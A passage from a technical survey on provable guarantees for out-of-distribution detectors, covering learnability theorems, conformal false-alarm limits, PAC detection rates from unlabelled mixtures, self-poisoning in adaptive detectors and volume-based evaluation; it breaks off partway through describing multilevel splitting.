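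Their result for a finite number of ordinary sources is more encouraging, and it covers a food classifier, which has only one. If the space of inputs is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ordinary source and any margin, however small, a single rule comes within that margin of both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every outlier source paired with it. The guaranteed error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n for n training examples. However, if the outlier sources include every distribution on a set S, and the menu again contains both "never" and "always", the all-or-nothing argument applies, and detection is learnable only if there are rules that flag every member of S with almost no false alarms.

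### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the learner use any alarm rule at all and ask which assumptions about the two sources make learning possible. They distinguish two kinds of success. Detection is uniformly learnable if a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the collection. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can keep drawing examples until it decides to stop, and is certain to stop eventually with a good rule, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. Their results are:

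| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the width of the ordinary support has a known limit |
| Disjoint supports, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, with the same limit |
| Disjoint supports, and the ordinary support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
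| As above, and the ordinary source has a density | Yes | No, even with the limit |

**Disjoint supports.** A learner can fail to detect outliers even when their support is disjoint from that of ordinary inputs. Suppose each input is a single number. In one case, ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every outlier is 2. In another, ordinary inputs are spread the same way except for a gap one millionth wide around some number x, and every outlier is exactly x. The supports are disjoint in both cases. A learner that draws 1,000 ordinary inputs in the first case has a 99.9% chance of drawing none from where the gap would be, so it can almost never tell the two cases apart from its sample. If it accepts nearly everything between 0 and 1, as it should in the first case, it will accept x for almost any choice of x and therefore miss every outlier in the second.

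Drawing more examples doesn't help, because the gap could be narrower still. Garov and Chaudhuri show that for any learner and any outlier fraction α, some pair of distributions with disjoint supports gives an expected error of at least about α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are outliers, the bound is about 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%, so no learner can guarantee much improvement over that.

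A model that describes ordinary data very well can also fail to detect outliers when the two have disjoint supports. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give a case with one million equally likely ordinary images and 10,000 outliers. A learned model assigns the outliers 1% of the total probability when they should have none. Each outlier then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly above the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each ordinary image. A detector that flags improbable images would rank every outlier as more ordinary than every ordinary image, for an AUC of 0%. A developer who tested the model on new ordinary images would see almost nothing wrong, since the average log-probability falls only from −13.82 to −13.83.

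If every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from the support of the ordinary inputs, a learner can safely accept anything within τ of a training example. As the sample grows, the accepted region covers more of the ordinary inputs.

Without a limit on width, no fixed sample size is enough. Suppose there are 300 inputs, all far apart, of which 200 are ordinary and equally likely and 100 are outliers, and the learner doesn't know which are which. After 100 ordinary examples, at least 200 inputs remain unseen, including all 100 outliers. The learner misses every outlier if it accepts the unseen inputs, and raises false alarms on at least half of the ordinary inputs if it flags them. The same problem arises for any sample size, and Garov and Chaudhuri base their no-free-lunch theorem on it.

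A limit on the width of the input region restricts how many separated inputs can fit in it. The required sample may still be impractically large, since covering a ball of radius 10τ in 3,072 dimensions takes at least 10^3072 balls of radius τ.

Garov and Chaudhuri call a density f smooth if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for constants C and γ that the learner knows in advance. This condition, called Hölder continuity, rules out the tiny gap unless C is very large. With γ = 1, the ordinary density would have to fall from about 1 to 0 within half a millionth, so C would have to be at least two million.

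Only one of the two densities needs to be smooth. The outliers' density is zero at every ordinary input, so if it is smooth, it can rise only slowly nearby, and the learner can accept small regions around its training examples and miss few outliers. If the ordinary density is smooth, few ordinary inputs lie close to outliers, and the learner can estimate that density and accept only the places where it is clearly above zero.

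**Convex support.** A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the support of the ordinary inputs is convex, a learner can accept the convex hull of its sample, the smallest convex set containing every training example, and never accept an outlier. But the hull can exclude most ordinary inputs. Suppose 99% of them are spread along a circle and the rest are spread inside it. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it contains at most 1% of the ordinary probability.

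This can't happen if the ordinary source has a density, because a density gives zero probability to a boundary. With enough samples, the hull then covers nearly everything. Still, no single sample size works for every such source, because the 99% could lie in an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the circle. Convexity is also hard to believe for raw pixels, because it would make a half-and-half blend of a pizza photograph and a salad photograph an ordinary input.

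### Certifying a detector that already exists

These learning theorems all concern an algorithm that must produce a good detector for every pair in some collection, using only ordinary examples. Certifying a detector is easier because the detector is fixed and its weights are known. The certifier can also choose which set of inputs to cover, and can decline to issue a certificate if a proof attempt fails.

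For example, suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever the average pixel value is below 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Every image whose values are all below 0.1 then raises an alarm, because an average can't be higher than the largest value. At 32 by 32 pixels this covers more than 10^4346 images, including what a phone sends when a finger blocks its camera. The detection rate on this set is 100% under every source, and the proof needed no outliers and no training data. It doesn't contradict the learning theorems, because the claim leaves out all other outliers. (The false alarm rate still has to come from a sample of ordinary pictures, some of which may be taken in dark restaurants.)

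The learning theorems matter when a claim depends on the unknown support of P. A supplier can't prove from ordinary examples alone that its detector flags everything outside that support, because no finite sample can rule out a gap like the one around x.

Seleznova and colleagues offer a certificate for individual inputs that does refer to the support. A network turns an input x into a feature vector h(x). Let S(h) be the average of h(X)h(X)ᵀ over ordinary inputs X drawn from P. The range of S(h) is the space spanned by ordinary feature vectors. By their theorem, if h(x) lies outside this space and h is continuous at x, then x is outside the support of P.

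To prove this, let v be the part of h(x) that lies outside the range. For ordinary inputs x', h(x') has no component along v, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. But h(x) has one, and by continuity so does h(x') for every x' close enough to x. If x were in the support, those nearby inputs would have positive probability, a contradiction.

This certificate can prove that an input is an outlier, but not that it is ordinary. If every ordinary feature vector has a third entry of zero, an input whose third entry is 0.2 is certainly an outlier, but an input whose third entry is zero could be ordinary or an outlier. The theorem therefore shows that some alarms are justified, but doesn't give a detection rate.

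It also requires the exact S(h), which nobody has. Seleznova and colleagues therefore prove a version for an estimate of S(h). Suppose S(h) has rank C, its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is λ, and the estimate is within ε of it. Then an input is certainly an outlier if less than 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε) of its feature vector's squared length lies along the estimate's top C directions. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 78%. If ε is at least a third of λ, the test can't certify anything. Both the rank and ε depend on the true ordinary source, so anyone using the certificate must either assume them or bound them from a sample, which requires further assumptions.

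### Do real outliers satisfy the helpful assumptions?

Detectors often work reasonably well on benchmarks, which seems to conflict with the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have some of the helpful properties in their table. Fang and colleagues likewise argue that detection is learnable when outlier images clearly differ from ordinary ones in subject and style. This is plausible for house numbers and photographs of animals, but less so for SSB-hard, where some "outliers" arguably belong to ImageNet's own categories.

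Samples can disprove these assumptions but can't confirm them. One image that both sources produce, like the picture that ImageNet and Places share, is enough to disprove disjoint supports, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the supports are disjoint. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider it reasonable to assume that the source of CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, would never produce a house number, but they call the assumption "untestable".

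The same goes for a separation of τ. The distance between the closest ordinary and outlier images in a collection sets an upper limit on τ, but an outlier outside the collection could be closer to an ordinary image. Smoothness is no easier to confirm, because testing a thousand examples can't reveal a gap a millionth wide.

Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that their theorems concern the worst pair in a collection, whereas nobody deliberately picks that pair when testing a detector. They suspect that results about the average pair would be more favourable. To compute that average, somebody would have to state how likely each outlier source is. They acknowledge that their results don't explain why detectors succeed on such varied benchmarks.

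A certificate should often include the helpful property in the definition of the set. The supplier can't check that all real outliers lie more than τ from the ordinary support, but it can limit its claim to saying that the detector flags inputs more than τ from every training example. Anyone with the training data can check whether a given input meets that description. Estimating how many real outliers meet it requires evidence from use.

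### Forms that a provable claim can take

For a fixed detector, the main forms are:

- With a stated confidence, the detector catches at least a given share of the outliers from a named source, or from any mixture of several named sources.
- With a stated confidence, it catches at least a given share of the outliers in the unlabelled mixture that a system receives, provided that outliers make up no more than a stated fraction of that mixture.
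- Under a stated measure on the space of all possible inputs, it accepts at most a given share of that space.
- It raises an alarm on every input that is more than a stated distance from the training data.
- For a given outlier, it raises an alarm on every input in a perturbation ball, meaning every input within a stated distance of that outlier.
- It raises an alarm on every input in a region that explicit inequalities describe, such as all images with no pixel value above 0.1.

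## Guaranteeing rates from normal and unlabelled data

A detector that always raises an alarm catches every outlier, so a promised detection rate is useful only alongside a limit on false alarms. The limit on false alarms is easier to prove because it concerns normal inputs, which the supplier already has. To limit misses as well, the supplier needs to know something about the outliers. For this, one method needs only an unlabelled sample collected during use and an upper limit on how many outliers it contains.

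### Limiting false alarms by rank

Conformal p-values turn any detector's score into an alarm with a limited false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard version and then strengthen it. The supplier trains the detector on some ordinary inputs and keeps n others, the calibration set, out of the training. For a new input x with score s(x), the p-value is

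p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score s(x) or higher) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means few ordinary inputs look as strange as x. A supplier who will accept a 5% false alarm rate sets the detector to raise an alarm whenever p(x) is 5% or less.

With 999 calibration inputs, the p-value is at most 5% if no more than 49 of them score at least as high as x, which puts x among the 50 highest scores out of 1,000. If x is an ordinary input, equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, this happens with probability 50/1,000, or 5%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

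The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration inputs and the new ordinary input is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. The proof uses no outliers and holds however good or bad the score is, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that scores every input at random would also have a false alarm rate of 5%, and it would catch only 5% of outliers.

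The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the supplier might have drawn, but the supplier has only one. Once the supplier fixes the threshold, the detector has a single false alarm rate, which may be higher or lower than 5%. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculates the exact spread with a binomial distribution. In the example, the rate exceeds some value u only if fewer than 50 of the 999 calibration inputs fall in the most outlying share u of the ordinary source. The rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 5% for nearly half of all sets.

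A supplier can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold. If the alarm goes off only above the 39th highest calibration score, instead of the 50th, the supplier can be 95% confident that this particular detector's false alarm rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give such confidence at every threshold at once, so the supplier may look at the calibration scores before choosing a threshold. Stricter thresholds can cause more misses.

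Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector that catches them all and has a 5% false alarm rate flags 100 outliers and about 495 ordinary inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, works with conformal p-values and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Other standard procedures fail because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's test, for example, pools the p-values of a batch to check whether it contains any outliers. With a large calibration set and a batch three times that size, a Fisher's test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

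Exchangeability fails if ordinary inputs change after calibration, or if the calibration inputs were special in some way. In Balachandran's tests on image, text and document data, detectors calibrated to a 10% false alarm rate on training data flagged 19.4% of new ordinary inputs. When calibrated instead on held-out inputs from the test source, they flagged 10.0%.

### Detection rates from an unlabelled mixture

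*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) takes its main example from surveys of freshwater insects. A classifier sorts the insects into known species, but each new sample also contains species it never learned. The biologists have clean data from the known species and can collect unsorted insects. They may also know roughly what share of a sample belongs to unknown species. The method uses this information to set a threshold with a guaranteed rate of detecting the unknown species. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with a stated confidence, the detection rate falls short of its target by no more than a stated margin.

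Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of ordinary, mixed and outlying inputs that score at or below a threshold t, and let α be the share of outliers in the mixture. The mixture contains only ordinary inputs and outliers, so

F_m(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αF_a(t).

Solving for the outliers gives

F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α,

which is the miss rate at threshold t. A tester who knows α can therefore calculate the miss rate without recognising a single outlier.

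Suppose 95% of clean inputs and 87.5% of mixed inputs score below the threshold. The table applies these rates to 1,000 mixed inputs under three assumed outlier shares. The true share is 10%.

| | Assume 8% | Assume 10% | Assume 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 920 | 900 | 800 |
| Ordinary inputs below the threshold (95%) | 874 | 855 | 760 |
| Outliers | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| Outliers below the threshold (the rest of the 875) | 1 | 20 | 115 |
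| Detection rate | 98.75% | 80% | 42.5% |

Overestimating the share of outliers gives a cautious estimate of the detection rate. Assuming a share of 20% counts 100 ordinary inputs as outliers, and only five of those raise an alarm, so the estimate falls from 80% to 42.5%. Underestimating the share is dangerous because a tester who assumes 8% will report almost perfect detection for a detector that misses one outlier in five.

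An overestimate is cautious only if the detector flags outliers at least as often as ordinary inputs, at every threshold. Liu and colleagues call such a detector admissible and expect most reasonable detectors to qualify. The energy score that rated most handwritten digits as more ordinary than ImageNet photographs would not qualify if the outliers were digits. The condition is equivalent to F₀(t) ≥ F_m(t), so the tester can check it on the two samples, up to sampling error.

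The upper limit on α has to come from outside the two samples. In the example, any share below about 7.9% is impossible, because it would make the number of missed outliers negative. Every larger share fits the data, up to 100%, where the whole mixture counts as outliers and the detection rate is 12.5%. The journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), cites a proof that, in general, no method can get a useful upper limit from the two samples without further assumptions. An expert may know an upper limit, or someone can label a random part of the mixture to get one.

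### The cost in data and false alarms

Dividing by α also magnifies sampling error. An α of 10% multiplies any error in the rate measured on the mixed sample by ten. If the tester measures 88% of mixed inputs below the threshold instead of 87.5%, the estimated detection rate drops from 80% to 75%.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most q + ε with confidence 1 − δ, Liu and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most q. They prove that this works if each of the two samples contains more than

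½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. For 95% confidence and a margin ε of five percentage points, that means:

| Outlier share | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

With q also at 5%, these samples guarantee a detection rate of 90%. Labelling, where possible, is far more efficient. If outliers make up 10% of the mixed inputs, labelling about 7,400 inputs would yield the roughly 740 outliers needed to get the same margin directly. The method is worth using when unlabelled inputs cost almost nothing and labelling is expensive, as it may be when an expert has to identify each insect.

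The first experiments used artificial data and an Isolation Forest, a detector that splits data at random and gives high scores to inputs that a few splits can isolate. With q at 5%, the detection rate often fell below 95% when the samples or the share of outliers were small, as the theory predicts. The detection rate generally reached 95% with larger samples and shares.

Liu and colleagues also ran tests on standard datasets. In the journal version, the detection rate for the four largest was very close to 95%. None of these had more than 10,000 inputs per sample, and at that size the theorem guarantees only about 67% when the outlier share is 10%. The theorem is evidently pessimistic, but a supplier can certify only the 67%.

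Across six non-image datasets and several outlier shares, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. The detection guarantee holds even for a poor detector, because the method lowers the threshold until enough outliers are above it. A buyer would therefore judge the detector by its false alarm rate. The clean sample also gives a limit on that rate, with a small allowance for sampling error.

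A loose upper limit on α can also raise the false alarm rate much more than the detection rate. When Liu and colleagues assumed a value of α that was 0.2 to 1 percentage points too high, the detection rate rose by at most 4.7 points, while the false alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 points.

They also tried nine methods of estimating the share from the data. Most of these estimate the smallest share consistent with the two samples, which can be lower than the true share if some outliers look ordinary. Several estimators worked well with enough data, but their own seriously underestimated the share on one dataset. Such an estimate can help in choosing a threshold, but the guarantee doesn't apply when the share is estimated this way.

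The guarantee still holds if future mixtures contain more or fewer outliers, provided that the outliers come from the same source as before. It no longer applies if the biologists move to a river with different unknown species. As with any measured rate, a weaker guarantee would still hold under an assumed limit on the share of outliers from new sources. Liu and colleagues consider their method unsuitable against an adversary, who can choose outliers that the mixture never contained.

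### Judging new surroundings by a robot's performance

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, treat a new source of environments as out-of-distribution if it raises the robot's expected cost. Cost is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. For a drone whose flying doesn't depend on colour, a building with differently coloured walls is in-distribution, while one with more obstacles probably isn't. Their detector judges a batch of trials, so it can't raise an alarm about a single strange input.

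To know when the cost has risen, the robot needs a limit on its expected cost in training conditions. This comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies when training adjusts a probability distribution over possible controllers. The designer fixes one distribution before seeing any data, training produces another, and the robot uses one controller drawn from the second. With confidence 1 − δ, the controller's expected cost is at most its average cost in m training environments plus √R, where

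R = [D + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)] / (2m)

and D measures how far the second distribution has moved from the first. Subtracting √R instead gives a lower limit.

In an invented example, a robot is trained in 1,000 environments, with D = 10 and 99% confidence. The margin √R is then about 12 percentage points, so if the robot failed in 10% of its training environments, its expected failure rate is at most about 22%. If it then fails in 10 of 20 new environments, its expected failure rate there is at least 22.6% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. This is just above the upper limit, so the robot can report that it is out of distribution, with at most a 6% chance of being wrong (1% for the upper limit and 5% for the lower limit).

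Farid and colleagues also limit what they call the false negative rate, the chance of labelling an environment source in-distribution when the expected cost has risen. This differs from a miss rate because the detector can also return "unknown". A detector that always returned "unknown" would have no false positives or false negatives. In the invented example, the robot could never label new environments safe, because the lower limit on its training cost is below zero.

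The limits depend on two random samples, the training environments and the new ones, and each must consist of independent draws from a single source. Nobody has to supply outliers in advance, but the robot has to run the trials, including any that go badly, before it can raise an alarm. Farid and colleagues report detection within a handful of trials, both in simulations and on real hardware, with a drone and a grasping arm. If conditions change again after those trials, the result no longer applies, and the robot has to collect new evidence.

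### Claimed detection rates that involve no outliers

Two other papers claim to guarantee detection using only normal data, without an unlabelled mixture or a redefinition of outliers. Each proof either concerns something other than missed outliers or depends on an assumption about the outliers.

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran try to bound the probability that a detector accepts an outlier. Their variational autoencoder, a neural network, compresses each image to a code of 16 numbers and learns a probability distribution over these codes. The detector accepts an image if its code lies where the codes of 200 calibration images are dense enough. To get the bound, they draw codes from the learned distribution, count how many the detector rejects, and calculate an upper limit on the rejection rate. In one run with a million codes,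 the detector rejected 4.32% and the limit was 4.33%.

These codes represent ordinary images, so rejecting one is a false alarm. Prashant and Easwaran acknowledge that they can't sample from the distribution of outliers, so they substitute a condition about ordinary data, but a limit on that condition doesn't limit how many outliers the detector misses. A detector that accepts everything would reject none of the million codes, so their formula would put its error below 0.003% with 99.9999% confidence, even though it misses every outlier.

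They tested the method on images from a driving simulator, with rain, low light and other roads as outliers. Their reported results compare the limit with the share of rejected codes, and the limit held as often as it should. This supports using it as a limit on false alarms for codes that the autoencoder generates. Applying it to real images assumes that the autoencoder has learned their distribution well enough.

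*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) studies detection in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Five autoencoders learn how each state of the environment leads to the next. The detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruct a new state with errors above a threshold, which is set using errors from the training environment. The paper claims a detection rate of 1 − δ for any δ the user picks.

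The threshold is the error that a share δ of the calibration errors fall below. With δ at 5%, a single autoencoder would flag about 95% of *ordinary* steps. Requiring all five autoencoders' errors to exceed the threshold lowers this rate. Each error falls below the threshold on about 5% of ordinary steps, so at least one does on at most 25% of them, and the detector would still flag at least 75%. Prashant and colleagues concede that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate.

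Even then, the detection rate depends on an unproved assumption that outliers produce errors at least as large as ordinary steps do. If this is true, one autoencoder catches at least about 95% of outliers, but the same reasoning guarantees only 75% for all five together. There is no guarantee if a changed environment is easier to reconstruct, for example because things in it hardly move. Given the no-free-lunch theorems, we should expect this gap in any claim based only on ordinary data.

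The method did fairly well as an ordinary detector. In four simulated tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, its overall AUC was between 76% and 88%, and it beat four earlier detectors on each task by one to eight points. But AUC doesn't measure whether the detector achieves the guaranteed rate at the corresponding threshold.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

The detectors described so far stay fixed after calibration, but some newer ones keep learning during use. They store inputs that look especially ordinary or especially outlying and compare later inputs with them. Nobody labels the stored inputs, so these detectors learn from their own guesses about which inputs are outliers.

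A July 2026 preprint by Balachandran, an independent researcher, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a detector adds the most outlying inputs of every batch to a store of "outliers". Even when a batch contains only ordinary inputs, some of them enter the store. Similar ordinary inputs then look more outlying, so they are more likely to be added too. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning.

In 96 combinations of network and data, the share of new additions that were wrong closely followed a + bρ, where ρ is the share of the store that consists of wrongly added inputs, a is about 0.05 and b is about 0.945. The store settles where the two shares are equal, at ρ = a/(1 − b), or roughly 91%. Without the feedback, b would be zero and only about 5% of the store would be wrong.

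The damage was worst when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts. In streams with bursts and at most 10% outliers, learning lowered the detector's AUC by an average of 16 percentage points, and by 11 points in a repeat with new random seeds. Detectors that stored ordinary-looking inputs instead lost about three points. These streams were artificial sequences of stored features from existing datasets, so they don't show how often real systems poison themselves.

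Balachandran prevents the spiral by comparing each candidate with a fixed reserve of ordinary inputs rather than with the store. The proof limits how fast wrong additions can accumulate, whatever the store already contains. It holds even if an adversary chooses the outliers, because a wrong addition is by definition an ordinary input, and the adversary doesn't control those. In the main experiments, wrong additions never exceeded 11.1% of the store. But at the same limit on false alarms, the protected detector's detection rate was lower than that of a detector that ignored the store, by a median of 11 percentage points. The guarantee covers only false alarms and wrong additions, so an adversary can still reduce the detection rate by sending outliers that look ordinary.

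Leaving a detector fixed also causes problems, as the 19.4% false alarm rate showed. A supplier that knows an upper limit on the share of outliers can recalibrate the detector on the unlabelled stream. For example, if the supplier wants at most 10% false alarms and knows that outliers make up at most 5% of inputs, it sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 9.5% of the stream. At least 95 of every 100 inputs are ordinary, so even if every flagged input were ordinary, the false alarm rate would be at most 9.5/95, or 10%. The actual procedure flags slightly less to allow for sampling error, and the proof requires the stream to be a random sample from the current mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers.

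Balachandran tested a version that estimates the outlier share from the data. This estimate needs a further assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm. In 1,695 tests where ordinary inputs had drifted, the false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The median detection rate was about two-thirds of what a detector calibrated with labels would achieve.

Some loss of detection is unavoidable. Suppose the original threshold flagged the 10% of ordinary inputs with the highest scores, and 5% of the stream now consists of outliers whose scores have the same distribution as that top 10%. Of every 1,000 inputs, 95 ordinary ones and 50 outliers then score above the threshold. The stream would look identical if it contained no outliers and ordinary inputs had changed so that 145 of every 1,000 scored above the threshold. To keep false alarms to 10% in this second case, a detector can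 flag only 100 of those 145. In the first case, that detector catches about 69% of the outliers, and no amount of unlabelled data can raise that figure. A fresh sample of inputs known to be ordinary would show which case applies.

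## Measuring what share of all inputs a detector accepts

A tester who has no outliers, and no upper bound on how many outliers a mixture contains, can measure how much of the space of possible inputs a detector accepts. This requires a reference measure, which assigns a size to every region of the space, usually its length, area or volume. A detector that accepts a thousandth of the space flags 99.9% of outliers spread evenly over the space. How much this reveals about real outliers depends on the measure, and volume is a very poor choice for raw images.

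### The smallest region that holds the ordinary inputs

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) defines anomalies relative to a reference measure M with a total of 1. Let h(x) be the density of the ordinary source P relative to M, meaning how many times as often P produces inputs near x as M does. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at most some threshold ρ, so which inputs are anomalous depends on both M and ρ. Many popular detectors implicitly take M to be uniform.

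With this definition, detection becomes a matter of telling ordinary examples from points drawn at random from M. If a detector accepts the region G, its weighted error is

[(1 − P(G)) + ρM(G)] / (1 + ρ).

The term 1 − P(G) is the false alarm rate, which a tester can estimate from ordinary inputs. M(G) is the size of the accepted region. Since M is known, the tester can calculate M(G) or estimate it by drawing points. The tester can therefore compare two detectors without any outliers.

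*Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) instead fixes the share β of ordinary inputs that the detector must accept. Among all regions G with P(G) ≥ β, the minimum-volume set has the smallest M(G). No other detector with the same limit on false alarms flags more of M than one that accepts exactly this set. If the source is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and M is ordinary volume, the set is an ellipsoid.

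A developer has to find this region from a sample. Scott and Nowak start with K candidate regions and pick the smallest one that contains at least a share β − ε of n ordinary examples, where ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)). With confidence 1 − δ, the chosen region holds at least β − 2ε of the ordinary source and is no larger than the smallest candidate that truly holds β. For 10,000 examples, a million candidates and 95% confidence, ε is about three percentage points, so a target β of 95% guarantees that the region holds at least 89% of the ordinary source. The proof works for any ordinary source if the examples are drawn from it independently. However, the experiments were in two dimensions, and Scott and Nowak describe their algorithms as practical only for small numbers of dimensions.

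### Scoring a detector without outliers

The mass-volume curve extends this idea to every threshold. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, plot the volume of the accepted region against the share of ordinary inputs it contains. A lower curve is better, and any score that ranks inputs by the density of the ordinary source achieves the lowest possible curve. The mass-volume curve resembles the ROC curve, whose area is the AUC, but uses the volume of the accepted region instead of the share of outliers accepted.

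*On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, 2015) introduced the excess-mass curve. Its value at t, the penalty per unit of volume, is the highest P(G) − t × volume(G) that any threshold achieves, so a higher curve is better.

Suppose each input is a number x between 0 and 1. Ordinary inputs have density 2(1 − x), so they are most common near 0 and become rarer towards 1. Detector A scores an input as more outlying the larger it is, and detector B scores an input as more outlying the farther it is from 0.5. To accept a share β of ordinary inputs, A must accept an interval of length 1 − √(1 − β), and B must accept one of length β.

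| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Length accepted, with 50% of ordinary inputs | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Length accepted, with 90% of ordinary inputs | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Length accepted, with 99% of ordinary inputs | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Excess mass at t = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

A has the best possible curve, and B does no better than a detector that scores inputs at random. But this ranking is wrong if the real outliers all lie near 0.02. When both detectors accept 90% of ordinary inputs, B accepts only numbers from 0.05 to 0.95 and so rejects every outlier, while A rejects none.

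The ranking also depends on the scale used to record the inputs. If a sensor recorded the square root of each number, the two detectors would still accept the same 90% of ordinary inputs, but the lengths they accept would be 0.83 for A and 0.75 for B. B would now look better, although neither detector's decisions have changed. The example is realistic because ordinary image files store brightness on a similarly curved scale.

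Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, tested whether comparing detectors by these curves gives the same results as comparing them on labelled outliers. He ran three detectors on 12 datasets, which gives 36 pairs to compare, and reduced each curve to the area under the part where the detector accepts most ordinary inputs. Excess mass agreed with AUC about which detector was better in 28 pairs (78%) and mass-volume in 27 (75%), compared with about half expected by chance. Goix suggests that the clearest failure may have come from outliers clustered close to the ordinary data, like those near 0.02.

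Goix could estimate volumes directly only for datasets with fewer than eight features. For the others, he drew five features at random, trained the detector on those alone, and averaged the results over 50 draws. The average can help someone choose a type of detector, but it doesn't measure the region that a finished detector accepts, because he trained a new detector for each draw.

### Counting the accepted inputs

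Marzari, Corsi and colleagues count the inputs on which a network violates a stated property (*The #DNN-Verification Problem*, 2023). For a detector, the property could be that it raises an alarm, and each violation would then be an input it accepts.

The exact algorithm relies on a verifier, a program that can prove whether any input in a box makes the network produce a certain output, called a violation. The algorithm counts all the inputs in a box that contains only violations, and none in a box that contains no violations. It cuts any other box in half and repeats both checks on each half. In a small example with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, it found that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs, or 87.7%, were violations. The algorithm proves this count instead of estimating it from samples, so the result has no confidence level.

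Such proofs soon require too much computation. Marzari and colleagues show that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known method does this efficiently for every formula. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes, the exact count took three to four hours with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

CountingProVe is a faster method that proves limits on the count with a stated confidence. It repeatedly cuts the box so that a sample of violations falls about equally on both sides, then keeps one side at random, until the exact algorithm can count the violations in the remaining piece in a fraction of a second. It then doubles that count once for every cut. Each violation had a one-in-two chance of being kept at each cut, so the result is right on average, however uneven the cuts were.

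To get a lower limit, CountingProVe multiplies each run's result by 2^−0.02, or about 0.986. By Markov's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of positive numbers, a single run then has at most a 98.6% chance of overstating the true count. That guarantee is very weak, but the chance that all of 350 independent runs overstate the count is at most 2^−7, or 0.8%. The lowest of the 350 scaled results is therefore a valid lower limit with more than 99% confidence. Counting the inputs that do not violate the property gives an upper limit in the same way.

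For a network with ten inputs, this placed the violation rate between 74.25% and 77.23% after five hours. Marzari and colleagues also tested networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. These networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes. It took four hours to establish that one of them violated a safety property on between 2.35% and 5.22% of the relevant inputs.

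Random sampling could have produced similar limits almost immediately. The tester knows the measure and can draw from it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 100,000 draws, the margin is about half a percentage point at 99% confidence. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reports running ten billion random inputs through a small six-input network in about three minutes. Exact counting is still useful when someone needs certainty or a list of the regions where the network fails.

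### Shares too small to appear in a sample

The zero-miss formula requires about a billion random draws to show with 95% confidence that a detector accepts at most three in a billion inputs. CountingProVe can't establish a bound this low, because the factor of 0.986 keeps its upper limit from falling much below 1.4%.

Webb and colleagues estimate smaller shares with multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Applied to a detector, it would work as follows:

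1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the measure and rank them by how close the detector comes to accepting them.
2. Keep the closest 1,000, and make the score of the last one the new level.
3. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, cancelling any step that would take it back across the level.
4. Repeat until the detector accepts at least a tenth of the inputs.

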